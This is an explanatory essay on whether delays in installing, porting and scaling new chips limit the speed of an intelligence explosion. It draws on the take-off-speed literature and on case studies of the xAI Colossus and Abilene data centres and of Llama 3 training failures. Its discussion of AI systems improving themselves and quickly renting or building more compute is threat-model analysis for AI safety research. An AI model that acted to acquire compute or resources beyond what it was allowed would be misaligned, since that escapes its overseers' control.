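# Does the time needed to put new hardware to use limit an intelligence explosion?

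## The claim, and the steps between a delivered chip and a better AI

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, so that progress becomes very fast. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965, in a paragraph that Yudkowsky (2013) reprints in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine "could design even better machines", which could design better ones in turn. Good did not say in that paragraph how long any of this would take.

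A modern AI system is a large neural network that learns from data in one long computation called a training run. Both training and later use run on thousands of specialised chips at a time. Compute means computing power, measured in operations per second for a machine and in total operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) for a training run. Better software gets more out of each operation, so forecasters also use effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. In an example from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that published a model of AI progress based on effective compute, one operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software.

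### The argument in premises

An AI that improves itself partly by acquiring more or better chips has to wait while someone installs them, adapts software to them and trains a new model on them. Some writers hold that this wait caps the speed of an intelligence explosion. Their argument runs:

1. To keep improving itself, an AI needs new hardware.
2. New hardware takes time to absorb.
3. Greater intelligence cannot shorten that time by much.
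4. So the time needed to absorb hardware limits the speed of an intelligence explosion.

The integration lag is the time between the delivery of new hardware and the point where it does useful AI work at close to its normal efficiency. The conclusion is only about the speed of an intelligence explosion, because a wait of some months in every round of improvement doesn't limit how capable the AI eventually becomes. How much the wait slows progress also depends on how much the AI improves in each round.

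Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman gave an early statement of the bound in a talk, which Sandberg (2010) summarised in *Why early singularities are softer*. He wrote that the first human-level AI will probably run near the limit of what its builders can afford, so little computing power will be left for more copies, and the explosion can at first grow only about as fast as hardware does. He thought the opposite likely if AI came late and there was already a hardware overhang, which AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines as a large stock of existing computers that could run the new software at once. Sandberg's bound concerns supply, or how fast the world makes more computing power, and the claim about absorption adds a further wait after the chips exist.

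A delay in putting new chips to use would stop self-improvement until they work if it needs them, but would only slow it if they merely help. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a simulation study from the research organisation Forethought, assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more compute and half from better software. Nobody measured that split for the purpose, but if it is roughly right, an AI would still make a good part of its progress without new chips. But software research also uses chips for experiments, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats a shortage of compute as the best objection to an explosion in software alone.

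The argument also assumes, though its four lines do not state it, that the waits happen one after another. If a company receives chips every month, the lag delays the first batch but does not change how many chips come into use each month after that. Rounds of self-improvement overlap less than these deliveries do. If the AI trained on this year's chips is to design next year's, the design work cannot begin until that AI exists.

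How much a given lag matters depends on how take-off speed is measured. Take-off speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, but writers choose different start and end points. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* (2014), measures from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of that chapter, lists his three classes as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, measures from human level to a hundred or a thousand times that, and would accept even a century-long climb as an explosion of sorts. Open Philanthropy's model measures from AI that could readily perform 20% of tasks to AI that could perform all of them. An unavoidable lag of a month would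 rule out a take-off of minutes to days but would be a minor delay in one lasting several years.

### From the loading dock to a better model

A large cluster, meaning thousands of chips wired together to work on one job, needs a building, cooling and as much electricity as a town. Most of the work on the site comes before delivery, and it adds to the integration lag only if the site isn't ready when the chips arrive and they have to sit unused. Planning and ordering early help a great deal. Clever problem-solving after the chips arrive helps less, because pouring concrete, laying cables and getting permits still take time.

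Once the chips arrive, technicians mount them in servers, mount the servers in racks, and connect power, cooling and network cables. They run test loads to find parts that fail early. This testing matters because a training job usually spans many machines working in step, and one slow machine or bad cable can hold up the rest.

The software comes next. Researchers write a model in a general programming framework, and a compiler and a library of kernels turn it into instructions for the chip. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a particular chip, such as attention, in which a language model weighs the parts of a text against one another. Good kernels exploit the chip's exact memory sizes and instructions, so a kernel that is fast on one chip may be slow on another, or may not run at all. Porting means changing software written for one kind of chip so that it runs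 correctly and fast on another. Engineers judge the speed by utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical peak that a real workload achieves. A port that gives the right answers at half the normal utilisation has the same effect as losing half the chips. AI is most likely to save time at this step, because nearly all of the work is thinking, writing code and running tests on a computer.

Software that works on eight chips may fail on eight thousand. Suppose each chip breaks down once every five years on average. In a cluster of 10,000, a chip will then break down every four hours or so, and in ordinary training one breakdown stops the job. Engineers therefore save the state of the run at intervals and write programs that restart it. Other faults appear only at full scale or after many hours, so testing each fix takes time on the cluster as well as engineers' effort.

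Then the training run can start. Its length follows from a division:

time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

A run of 10²⁶ operations on 50,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, takes 58 days at 40% utilisation and 116 days at 20%, so software that is poorly adapted to the chips also delays this step. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), put the training of a new leading model at about three months. Developers partly choose this duration, since with more chips they can either finish sooner or train a bigger model. A cleverer AI could reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given ability, but the remaining operations would still take time to run.

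After training, the developer refines and tests the model, then copies it to the chips where it will serve customers or, in a self-improvement loop, work on the next round of research. The integration lag covers installation, software and scaling up; training and deployment take additional time. New chips may also speed up research without a new training run, by running more copies of an existing AI.

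### Four kinds of new hardware

How much of this work a delivery requires depends on the hardware. Adding more of a chip already in use is easiest, because the kernels, compiler and staff experience carry over. The new work is on the building and cabling and, if the cluster is larger than earlier ones, on the faults that come with its size.

A chipmaker's new chip usually runs programs written for its previous one, because chipmakers have a strong incentive to keep their customers' code working. But kernels tuned for the old chip leave part of the new one idle, and a new chip that needs more power or cooling can require different racks or a different building.

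Switching to another maker's chip means changing the code itself. The chip needs a different compiler, different kernels and a different library for communication between chips, and engineers have yet to learn what problems to expect. A new design is harder still, because little or no software exists for it and nobody knows its faults. When a program fails, the cause may be in the program, the compiler or the chip.

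This ranking assumes equal preparation. A company that designs its own chip can write the compiler using a simulator while the factory makes the first samples, and may then be quicker than a rival that switches suppliers in a hurry. In an intelligence explosion, an AI that only bought more of the same chip would face the shortest lag, but it would depend on how many the factories could make. An AI that designed better chips would depend less on factory output but would face the hardest kind of integration.

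### Where the disagreement comes from

Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects the premise that self-improvement has to wait for hardware. He supposes that an AI can make large gains by better using the computing power it has, or can quickly rent or otherwise obtain, without new chip factories or anything else that involves "a long, unavoidable delay". He explains in a footnote that, for an agent that can reinvest its gains, a hundredfold return in a year is far worse than a 1.001-fold return in an hour. Reinvested every hour for a year, the smaller return compounds to a factor of about 6,300. The comparison holds only if the small gains keep coming, and Yudkowsky grants that changes to the AI's code hit a ceiling at some point. He treats buying more processor time as an intermediate case between rewriting code and building factories.

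Yudkowsky's evidence that hardware can stay nearly fixed comes from biology. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he credits most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. He infers that large gains in intelligence may need only existing computers. The inference is weak for engineered systems, where the trade-off between size and design may be quite different, and he admits he knows relatively little about the returns on size.

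His account of the first nuclear reactor, which went critical in Chicago in December 1942, is more useful for the question of delay. In a reactor, splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. About 0.6% of those neutrons emerge late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. Each neutron in the Chicago reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones, or 0.9946 without the late ones. The reaction therefore needed the late neutrons to sustain itself, and it doubled every two minutes. If the immediately released neutrons had reached 1.0006 on their own, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

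Yudkowsky uses a term from nuclear physics, though he says he isn't arguing by analogy. He calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains without first building chip factories. The two sides disagree about whether AI can do this. If improvement on existing chips sustains itself, the hardware lag hardly matters. If it falls just short, and growth continues only because new chips keep arriving, the lag determines the pace of growth, even if the new chips supply a small part of the total gain.

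Bostrom's chapter models the rate of change in intelligence as optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (the system's resistance to improvement). According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom thinks the recalcitrance of hardware could be low, because a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines, and the world's installed capacity might grow quickly if demand from AI drove prices up. One reader in the group's discussion doubted that buying machines would still offer such an easy gain, since a project on the verge of human-level AI would presumably have bought them already.

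Bostrom's equation has no term for waiting. Its recalcitrance term measures how much effort a gain requires, but a lag is time that passes however much effort one spends. This omission matters because hardware can take little effort to obtain and still arrive late: a buyer might sign an order in an afternoon and wait half a year for delivery.

Sebastian Benthall, of the School of Information at UC Berkeley, took up the same equation and asked what happens if recalcitrance rises. As Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, sets it out, let *I* stand for intelligence, and let optimisation power be *aI* + *b*, where *aI* is the system's own contribution and *b* that of outsiders. With constant recalcitrance *k*,

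d*I*/d*t* = (*aI* + *b*) / *k*

and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in step with intelligence, as *cI* + *d*, then

d*I*/d*t* = (*aI* + *b*) / (*cI* + *d*)

and as *I* becomes large the rate settles at *a*/*c*. Growth is then linear, and no explosion follows.

To find out which case is realistic, Benthall examined one ability, prediction, in an idealised reasoner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem. The reasoner can improve its calculations only until they are perfectly accurate and run as fast as its hardware allows. It has no rational way to improve the beliefs it starts from. Better data would help without limit, but data come from outside the reasoner. To predict better, a system would therefore need "foremost to acquire faster hardware and better data".

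Showing that hardware sets a ceiling does not show how far below it a system is. Real systems only approximate Bayes' theorem, often crudely, and an AI might improve the approximation for a long time before reaching the limit of its hardware. Benthall does not claim to have a decisive argument against an intelligence explosion. His paper bears on whether new hardware is necessary, but it does not estimate how long acquiring that hardware would take. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argues that Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers rely on implausible assumptions about growth, an objection that does not depend on how long it takes to put new chips to use.

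*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay from December 2018, introduced the need to adapt software into the dispute. It argues that many algorithms gain little from extra processors until someone finds a way to split them into parts that run in parallel, and that developing efficient parallel versions takes a long time. A young superintelligence could help with this work only as far as its limited initial hardware allowed, so progress would alternate between small improvements in software and small additions of hardware.

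Neural networks have proved easier to split than the essay suggested, and developers now train single models on many thousands of chips. The essay gives no figures for how much labour each increase in scale takes. It also says that building the physical and social infrastructure for a superintelligence would take many years or even decades, but doesn't work through an example.

Loosemore argues against the premise about intelligence. He concedes that extra effort cannot speed up some processes, since nine women cannot produce a baby in one month, but he thinks it impossible to know in advance which experiments are like that. Someone who waits for a silicon crystal to grow in order to study how chips form may be waiting only because they lack a cleverer experiment. He also thinks the time needed to double an AI's intelligence depends heavily on the type of machine. If the first human-level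 AI ran on ordinary hardware, so that doubling its intelligence took only more machines and a modest number of software changes, the doubling might take two months. It might take five years if the AI ran on an extremely expensive supercomputer of unusual design and the owners moved slowly. Those durations are illustrations, and he gives no data for them.

### Three loops and their waits

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give the most systematic treatment of delay in this literature. They describe three feedback loops through which better AI leads to still better AI. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods on the chips it already has. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which existing factories then make. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories and chips. The table gives Forethought's estimates, which the essay describes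 as very rough. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

| Loop | Waits within the loop | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model; less for refinements after training | about 50% | about 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Months to bring new technology into factories, then many months to print a stock of chips | about 65% | about 6 orders of magnitude |
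| Chip production | Years to build factories | about 80% | about 5 orders of magnitude on Earth |

A loop accelerates if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output, because each doubling then takes less time than the one before. The percentages set aside human obstacles such as regulation and conflict. They are lower for loops with shorter waits, so Forethought considers the software loop, which is the quickest, the least likely to sustain an explosion on its own. If software is enough, new chips barely matter. If AI took over software research and chip research on the same day, and new chips took a year to appear, the software loop could run four times before the first chip left the factory. If software is not enough, the explosion has to run through loops with waits of many months to years.

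Forethought accepts a mild form of the claim, giving these delays as one reason an extremely sudden jump is unlikely. But it argues that developers in a hurry would exhaust the fastest sources of improvement before turning to slower ones, and would look for ways to speed up the slower ones, for instance by inventing quicker methods of building factories. Current delays are therefore a starting point for an estimate, and an AI-driven industry might shorten them.

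The table has no entry for the period between a printed chip and the start of a training run, which includes installation, porting and debugging. We cannot estimate the length of this period from general reasoning, but we can from records of real hardware if we ask the same three questions about each case.

- How long was the lag? The count should run from delivery to work at normal efficiency, and the first successful job, which companies like to announce, may come well before that.
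- What caused it? The candidates include building work, missing parts, software that nobody had yet written, faults that appeared only at scale, and a plain decision to wait.
- Would faster thinking have shortened it? A quicker programmer finds a compiler bug sooner. A late transformer arrives no earlier for having a cleverer customer, unless the customer had the foresight to order it in time.

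## Building a large computing cluster: xAI's Colossus

Elon Musk's AI company xAI built its first large cluster, Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. It ran on about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which other companies already used to train models, so xAI had little software to port. Most of the work was finding a building, powering it and installing the machines.

### The first 100,000 chips

On 2 September 2024 Musk posted that his staff had brought the cluster online over the weekend, 122 days after they started (Fortune, 2024). An October press release from NVIDIA (2024) also gave 122 days and added that training began 19 days after the first rack of servers rolled onto the floor. Both figures come from the companies that built the cluster. Kennedy, an outside visitor, also gives 122 days in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build*, but Supermicro sponsored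 his tour.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* is a better check. It is a dated record from a research organisation that tracks large data centres through satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements. Epoch dates the first visible work, a new road at a former Electrolux factory, to 24 April 2024, 131 days before Musk's announcement, so his figure is about right for the construction. Fortune wrote that xAI selected the site only in June, but work had begun by then, so June is probably when the public heard of it. Epoch's date for the full 100,000 chips is the date of Musk's post and may be based on it.

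The 19 days ended when a first training job started, which did not require the whole cluster. In an earlier post, reprinted in Converge Digest's *xAI Activates ‘Project Colossus’ in Memphis with 100K H100 GPUs* (2024), Musk said that training had started at about 4:20 that morning and described the cluster as having 100,000 H100s. Epoch estimates that the site had only about 25,000 on 11 August, with 35 megawatts (MW) of power for the computers, so the first job probably ran on a fraction of the chips. HotHardware's *Configuring 100K NVIDIA H200 GPUs Usually Takes Years* also calls the 19 days a little misleading, because they cover only the time from setting up the hardware to its first use in training.

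If Epoch's estimates are right, xAI took 109 days to get the first quarter of the chips running, then got the other three quarters running in 22 days, at about 3,400 chips a day. Most of the time went into preparing the site.

"Online" in September meant that the chips had power and a network. Neither company published the utilisation of the early training jobs, so outsiders can't tell when the cluster reached its normal efficiency. NVIDIA, which sells the network, reported that the network maintained 95% data throughput, against 60% for standard Ethernet. That figure describes how well data moved between machines, which is only one factor in how fast a model trains. Failures during long training runs can also cause delays after a cluster has opened.

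Musk promised to double the cluster to 200,000 chips within a few months. *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, a blog post by the vendor Introl, says that this took 92 more days, which would put completion in early December if counted from the September announcement. Epoch dates the 200,000 chips to 17 February 2025, 168 days after that announcement. On that day xAI reported jobs running on more than 150,000 chips. This is stronger evidence than a count of installed hardware because it shows that most of the cluster was in use.

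In September 2025 xAI was replacing air-cooled chillers with cooling towers, and Epoch estimates that this work reduced the site's usable computing power by about a quarter until early November.

### What the 122 days left out

Using the factory saved xAI the time needed to construct a building, but electricity was harder to get. According to Cleanview, utilities told Musk's team that supplying the first cluster would take years, so xAI brought in mobile gas generators. Cleanview compares the resulting four months with waits of five years or more in Virginia and in PJM, a grid that serves much of the eastern United States. A developer might face such waits there, but Memphis is in neither area, so the comparison doesn't show how long xAI would have waited.

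xAI ran the generators before it had permits for them. International Business Times Australia's *xAI's Memphis Data Center Sparks Outrage Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines* reports a claim by the Southern Environmental Law Center that the company used as many as 35 unpermitted turbines from June 2024. xAI removed the unpermitted ones after the centre gave notice that it would sue. Clubic's *Le data center xAI d’Elon Musk fonctionnerait avec près de 50 turbines* adds that the 15 remaining turbines received a permit in July 2025, ten months after the cluster opened. A company that had waited for the permit might have applied earlier and received it sooner, but it would hardly have finished in 122 days.

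The permanent power supply also came later. Satellite images from March 2025 show a second substation almost connected, and a third looked complete and connected in February 2026.

The count also excludes the time Nvidia spent designing and making the chips, and any planning xAI did before work began on the site. Infrastructure Research's newsletter *The Factory That Changed Everything* claims that public records showed signs of the project 187 days before its announcement on 5 June 2024, which would mean planning had begun by December 2023. The claim is weak because one of the records the newsletter lists comes from the Mississippi county where xAI later put the turbines for its second data centre.

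### Colossus 2 and Abilene

xAI began clearing land beside an existing building in Memphis on 28 February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. By 19 October the site had a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors, a newer Nvidia product, and 239 MW for its computers. Epoch dates a second cluster of the same number of chips to 6 April 2026, when capacity was 490 MW. By 15 June capacity had reached 946 MW, and the chips together had the speed of about 1.1 million H100s.

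Musk's announcements came before these dates. On 17 January 2026 he posted that Colossus 2 was operational and called it the first gigawatt training cluster in the world (a gigawatt is 1,000 MW). 3DTested compared this claim with satellite evidence of about 350 MW of cooling, and Epoch's record for that month lists 239 MW for the computers. Part of the site was operating, but the site didn't reach a gigawatt, including power for cooling, until between April and June.

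SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a document for investors ahead of its public share sale, says the company brought the second cluster online in 64 days. SpaceX cites this as evidence of how fast it can expand its facilities "once built", so the 64 days don't show how long a new data centre takes. The same document says a large data centre on undeveloped land usually takes about two years.

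Epoch AI's latest figures differ. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still gave 946 MW on 6 November, but Epoch's undated overview of all the sites gives 1,246 MW, with chips equal in speed to about 1.5 million H100s. Epoch projects 1,531 MW for early 2027. These are estimates of capacity, and the computers may draw less power. Epoch expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

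OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, was built on land that was bare except for a substation from 2022. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the clearing of land for the first two of eight buildings to 31 May 2024. Oracle began delivering racks about a year later, in June 2025, and the first building was fully operational around 26 September 2025. On 10 September 2026, Oracle said it had delivered six buildings, totaling 618 MW. Epoch estimates that the last two followed around 1 November and brought the campus to its full 824 MW, but Oracle has not confirmed this (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*).

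| | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 | Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Former factory | Existing building and cleared land | Bare land with a substation |
| First visible work | 24 April 2024 | 28 February 2025 | 31 May 2024 |
| First large block running | 2 September 2024, 139 MW | 19 October 2025, 239 MW | 26 September 2025, 103 MW |
| Days between the two | 131 | 233 | 483 |
| Latest estimate | 340 MW | 1,246 MW | 824 MW |

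The blocks differ in size, and the evidence for their dates also varies. Epoch AI warns that some companies call a site operational when it first draws power, and others when the computers first come online. Where Epoch AI has no direct evidence, it assumes that operation begins 150 days after the roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network.

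Abilene gives the clearest measure of the integration lag. About three months passed between the delivery of the first racks and the point when the first building was fully working. Epoch estimates that this building holds about 50,000 GB200s. It inferred the end date partly from parked cars and finished equipment in satellite images. The average chip waited less than three months because the chips did not all arrive on the first day. The lag excludes the year of construction before the first delivery, but that construction would still delay an AI developer that needed a new building.

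### Power and permits in 2026

xAI repeated its approach to electricity at Colossus 2, with one change. It put the turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, and Epoch suggests that it may have done so to get faster approval. Mississippi's regulator classes turbines on trailers as mobile, Clubic reports, and lets them run for a year without a permit. In March 2026 the state also issued a permit for 41 permanent turbines.

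In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP sued over 27 unpermitted turbines. By July there were 59, according to regulators' emails cited in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026). SpaceX has since failed to get the case dismissed (Tom's Hardware, *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*). The dispute has not yet kept Colossus 2 from growing, but a ruling against the company could deprive the site of power it already uses.

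On 3 August 2026 Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres seeking a connection to the main Texas grid. ERCOT, which operates that grid, responded the same day by pausing its first joint study of large new users and ceasing to approve the switch-on of data centres of 75 MW or more. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to halt permits for data centres until the audit was complete.

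The permit pause ended on 16 November, before ERCOT had finished its audit. Kern reports that the first permit afterwards appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project at its Starbase site. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the separate pause on grid approvals. By then that pause had lasted 117 days, almost as long as xAI says it took to build Colossus.

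ERCOT said in August that it aimed to finish the audit by December, according to Walton's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (2026). On 3 December, KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported that 95% of the projects had answered ERCOT's questions. ERCOT planned to finish by 10 December and present its findings to the state's utility commission on 17 December. The wait may last longer, because governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January, has promised a moratorium on data centres.

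One cause of the pause is that serious developers have to wait while officials sort their requests from speculative ones. Requests for new connections totaled 474 gigawatts in August, while the record peak demand on the whole grid was a little over 90 gigawatts. The chair of the utility commission has said that much of this load will never come. In September ERCOT provisionally put 204 projects totaling 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and left 373 projects out of the study.

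Developers can avoid the queue by generating their own power. Abbott's order may not apply to sites that never connect to the grid or that lie outside ERCOT's territory, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Kern observes that the Texas projects now going ahead tend to have their own power and a committed customer, and cites an off-grid plant that Chevron is building for Microsoft. Abilene uses both on-site gas and the grid. Outside Texas, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted in September to pause new data-centre applications, according to a headline alongside DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

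### Which days a faster planner could save

No public record shows how much of the time on these projects went to thinking and coordinating, to physical work, and to waiting for suppliers or permits, so the division in the table is a judgement based on what each step involves.

| Step | Time | Mainly | Could a much faster planner shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a site, designing the cluster and ordering parts | Unknown, partly before the 122 days | Thinking and coordinating | Yes, by a lot |
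| Preparing the Colossus building and starting up the first quarter of the chips | 109 days | Physical work | Somewhat, through better scheduling and fewer mistakes |
| First rack to first training job at Colossus, within the step above | 19 days | Physical work, with some fault-finding | Somewhat |
| Installing the other three quarters | 22 days | Physical work | Very little |
| Construction at Abilene before the first racks | About a year | Physical work and waiting for suppliers | Somewhat, by ordering earlier |
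| Getting a large grid connection | Often years | Waiting | Only by finding another source of power |
| The Texas pause on grid approvals | 117 days by 28 November | Waiting | No |

If a quarter of the 131 days at Colossus were spent on decisions, design and fault-finding that held up everything else, a planner that did all of this instantly would have finished in about 98 days. If the share were half, which seems high for a job that was mostly cabling, plumbing and electrical work, the planner would have finished in about 66 days. More workers and longer shifts could shorten the physical part further, but a cleverer planner would still have to hire and supply the workers.

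The choice of plan mattered more than the speed of planning. Counting from the first work on each site, Colossus had its first large block running 352 days sooner than Abilene, and much of that gap must come from using an existing building and rented turbines. Choosing them took thinking, so premise 3 of the argument, that greater intelligence cannot shorten the wait by much, is too strong for construction.

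However, these shortcuts require an empty factory of the right size, turbines for hire and a regulator who does not step in. Such conditions become harder to find as projects grow and competitors copy the shortcuts. Even with its experience from the first site, xAI took 233 days to get the first cluster running at Colossus 2, though that cluster was larger.

The delay matters less after the first cluster, because building phases can overlap, as regular chip deliveries do. Between October 2025 and June 2026, Colossus 2 grew by about 3 MW a day on average, and xAI could use the finished parts while builders worked on the next ones.

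Renting computing power can be even faster than building it. In May 2026 the AI developer Anthropic agreed to use all the computing power of Colossus 1, more than 220,000 chips, and said that it would have access within the month. This supports Yudkowsky's point that an AI might quickly rent more computing power without waiting for anyone to build it. But the deal only moved existing chips from one user to another, so an AI can grow this way only until it has rented all the computing power that others are willing to give up.

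## Running one training job on more of the same chips: Llama 3

A company that adds more of a chip it already uses can keep its software, so once the building is ready, its main task is to get all the chips working together on one job. Meta described this work in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, which had 405 billion parameters (the numbers a neural network learns), on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips.

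### Splitting a model across thousands of chips

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and 405 billion parameters take about ten times that at two bytes each. Engineers therefore have to divide the model as well as the data. Meta combined four methods:

- Tensor parallelism splits a single large table of parameters, so that several chips each do part of one multiplication. These chips exchange results constantly, and Meta kept each such group within a server of eight.
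- Pipeline parallelism gives different layers of the network to different groups of chips, which pass their results along as on an assembly line.
- Context parallelism cuts a long text into segments and gives each group of chips some of them.
- Data parallelism repeats the whole arrangement many times, with each repetition training on different text. After every step the repetitions combine the corrections they have calculated, so that the model stays the same everywhere.

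For most of the training, Meta used tensor groups of 8 GPUs, pipelines of 16 stages and 128 data-parallel groups, for a total of 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 GPUs.

Adding chips to a training job adds communication and waiting. Meta reached a utilisation of 43% on 8,192 chips and 41% on 16,384. Speed per chip fell from 430 to 400 trillion operations per second, so twice as many chips trained the model 1.86 times as fast. Meta attributes the drop to the fixed amount of text processed per step, because doubling the number of groups of chips halved the text each group received. With less text, a pipeline spends a larger share of its time filling and emptying, when it is partly idle. With *P* stages, *V* blocks of layers on each stage and *M* pieces of text per step, the ratio of idle to working time is (*P* − 1) / (*V* × *M*), so halving *M* doubles that ratio. Utilisation was 38% for very long texts,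 which also needed context parallelism.

Distance adds to the delay. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the network that Meta later built for more than 100,000 chips, in which a message to another building takes about 30 times as long as one within a rack. Engineers can keep much of this delay from slowing training by placing the chips that exchange the most data close together and sending data while the chips calculate.

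### A stop every three hours

One failed chip can stop the whole job. Meta counted 466 interruptions of the Llama 3 run over 54 days, including 47 it had planned for maintenance or for changes to settings and data. Faulty chips caused 148 of the 419 unplanned interruptions, the chips' main memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches or cables 35. Meta attributed about 78% of these 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

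The run still spent more than 90% of elapsed time on useful training. This share is separate from utilisation, which measures speed while the job is running. Meta planned to use 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the model. At 400 trillion operations per second on each of 16,384 chips, that takes 67 days without stops, or 75 days if 90% of the time is spent on useful training. On these figures, interruptions added about a week at most to Llama 3's training.

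There are 1,296 hours in 54 days, so an unplanned stop came about every 3.1 hours. Multiplied by the number of chips, this gives one stop per 50,700 hours of work by a single chip, or nearly six years. If the rate per chip stays the same,

time between stops = 50,700 hours ÷ number of chips

A job on 100,000 chips would then stop about every 30 minutes, and one on 131,072 chips about every 23.

But the rate of interruptions per chip varies a lot between clusters. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports over 40 interruptions in two weeks for OPT-175B, an earlier Meta model trained on 992 chips. *TrainMover* (2024) gives 7.9 hours between failures for a Meta job on 1,024 chips. Both are roughly one interruption per 8,000 chip-hours. The sources may count interruptions differently, but their figures suggest that Llama 3 had about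 a sixth as many per chip-hour. Its training run therefore stopped only about two and a half times as often, despite using sixteen times as many chips.

### What each stop costs

Engineers call each saved state of a training run a checkpoint. A stop wipes out the work done since the last one, which on average is half the interval between checkpoints. Someone or something then has to find the fault, replace the machine, reconnect the chips and load the checkpoint. If saving takes *s*, the interval is *t*, restarting takes *r* and the time between stops is *M*, then

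share of time lost ≈ *s*/*t* + (*t*/2 + *r*)/*M*

Saving more often reduces the work that must be repeated after a failure, but it also means more time spent saving. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* derives the best interval between saves, √(2*sM*), where *s* is the time each save takes and *M* is the average time between failures. For Llama 3, with saves of about 2.5 seconds, the best interval is about four minutes, and saving and repeated work together take 2.1% of the time. With eight times as many chips, the best interval would be about 80 seconds and the loss about 6%.

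That calculation leaves out *r*, which matters more when stops are more frequent. The table includes it, using the Llama 3 failure rate and ignoring the time spent saving.

| Checkpoint every | Restart takes | Time lost on 16,384 chips | Time lost on 131,072 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 13% | Most of it |
| 4 minutes | 10 minutes | 6% | 52% |
| 4 minutes | 1 minute | 2% | 13% |

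In the top row, the larger job would usually stop before reaching its next checkpoint. Methods that are wasteful but workable on 16,384 chips would make the larger job almost useless. Restarting faster would help more than any change to the checkpoints.

Epoch AI concludes that failures will not limit the size of training runs. If chips keep copies of each other's state in memory instead of sending it to central storage, saving is so quick that a Llama 3 job could grow to about 560 million chips before failures came as fast as saves. However, it adds that putting such methods into practice takes significant engineering work, and this work delays the use of new chips.

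### Recovery in 2025 and 2026

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has built much of this. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 97% effective training time for a three-month job on 9,600 chips. The system copies the state of the job into the memory of other machines at every step, which slows the job by less than 0.9%. It also keeps spare machines ready, four for a job on 1,024 machines. If it can't quickly locate the fault, it removes a whole group of machines, even though perhaps six of the eight in the group are healthy.

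Most recoveries at ByteDance take a minute or two. The system detects a network failure within 30 to 60 seconds, while the standard software waits about ten minutes. For the most common kind of chip error, locating the fault and restarting takes another 93 seconds on average. In 19 jobs on at least 9,600 chips, automatically removing a machine resolved 33% of failures, trying again resolved 23%, and going back to an earlier version of the code resolved 9%.

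Some faults take far longer, such as when a chip produces wrong numbers without reporting an error and every other chip then trains on them. In *Gemini* (2023), the report on its first Gemini models, Google expected such silent corruption to affect training every week or two. When invalid numbers appeared in a ByteDance job, recovery took over an hour on average. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37 interruptions of this kind in a Meta job on about 32,000 chips came from seven machines, and that tracing the causes took from several hours to several days. A better diagnostician would help, but reproducing a rare fault would still take machine time.

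That Meta job had 95% to 97% effective training time, so stopping everything and restarting from a checkpoint still worked at 32,000 chips. On 100,000 chips, Meta expected a failure every 18 minutes and measured recovery times of up to ten minutes. If every recovery took ten minutes, only eight of every 18 minutes, or 44%, would go to training.

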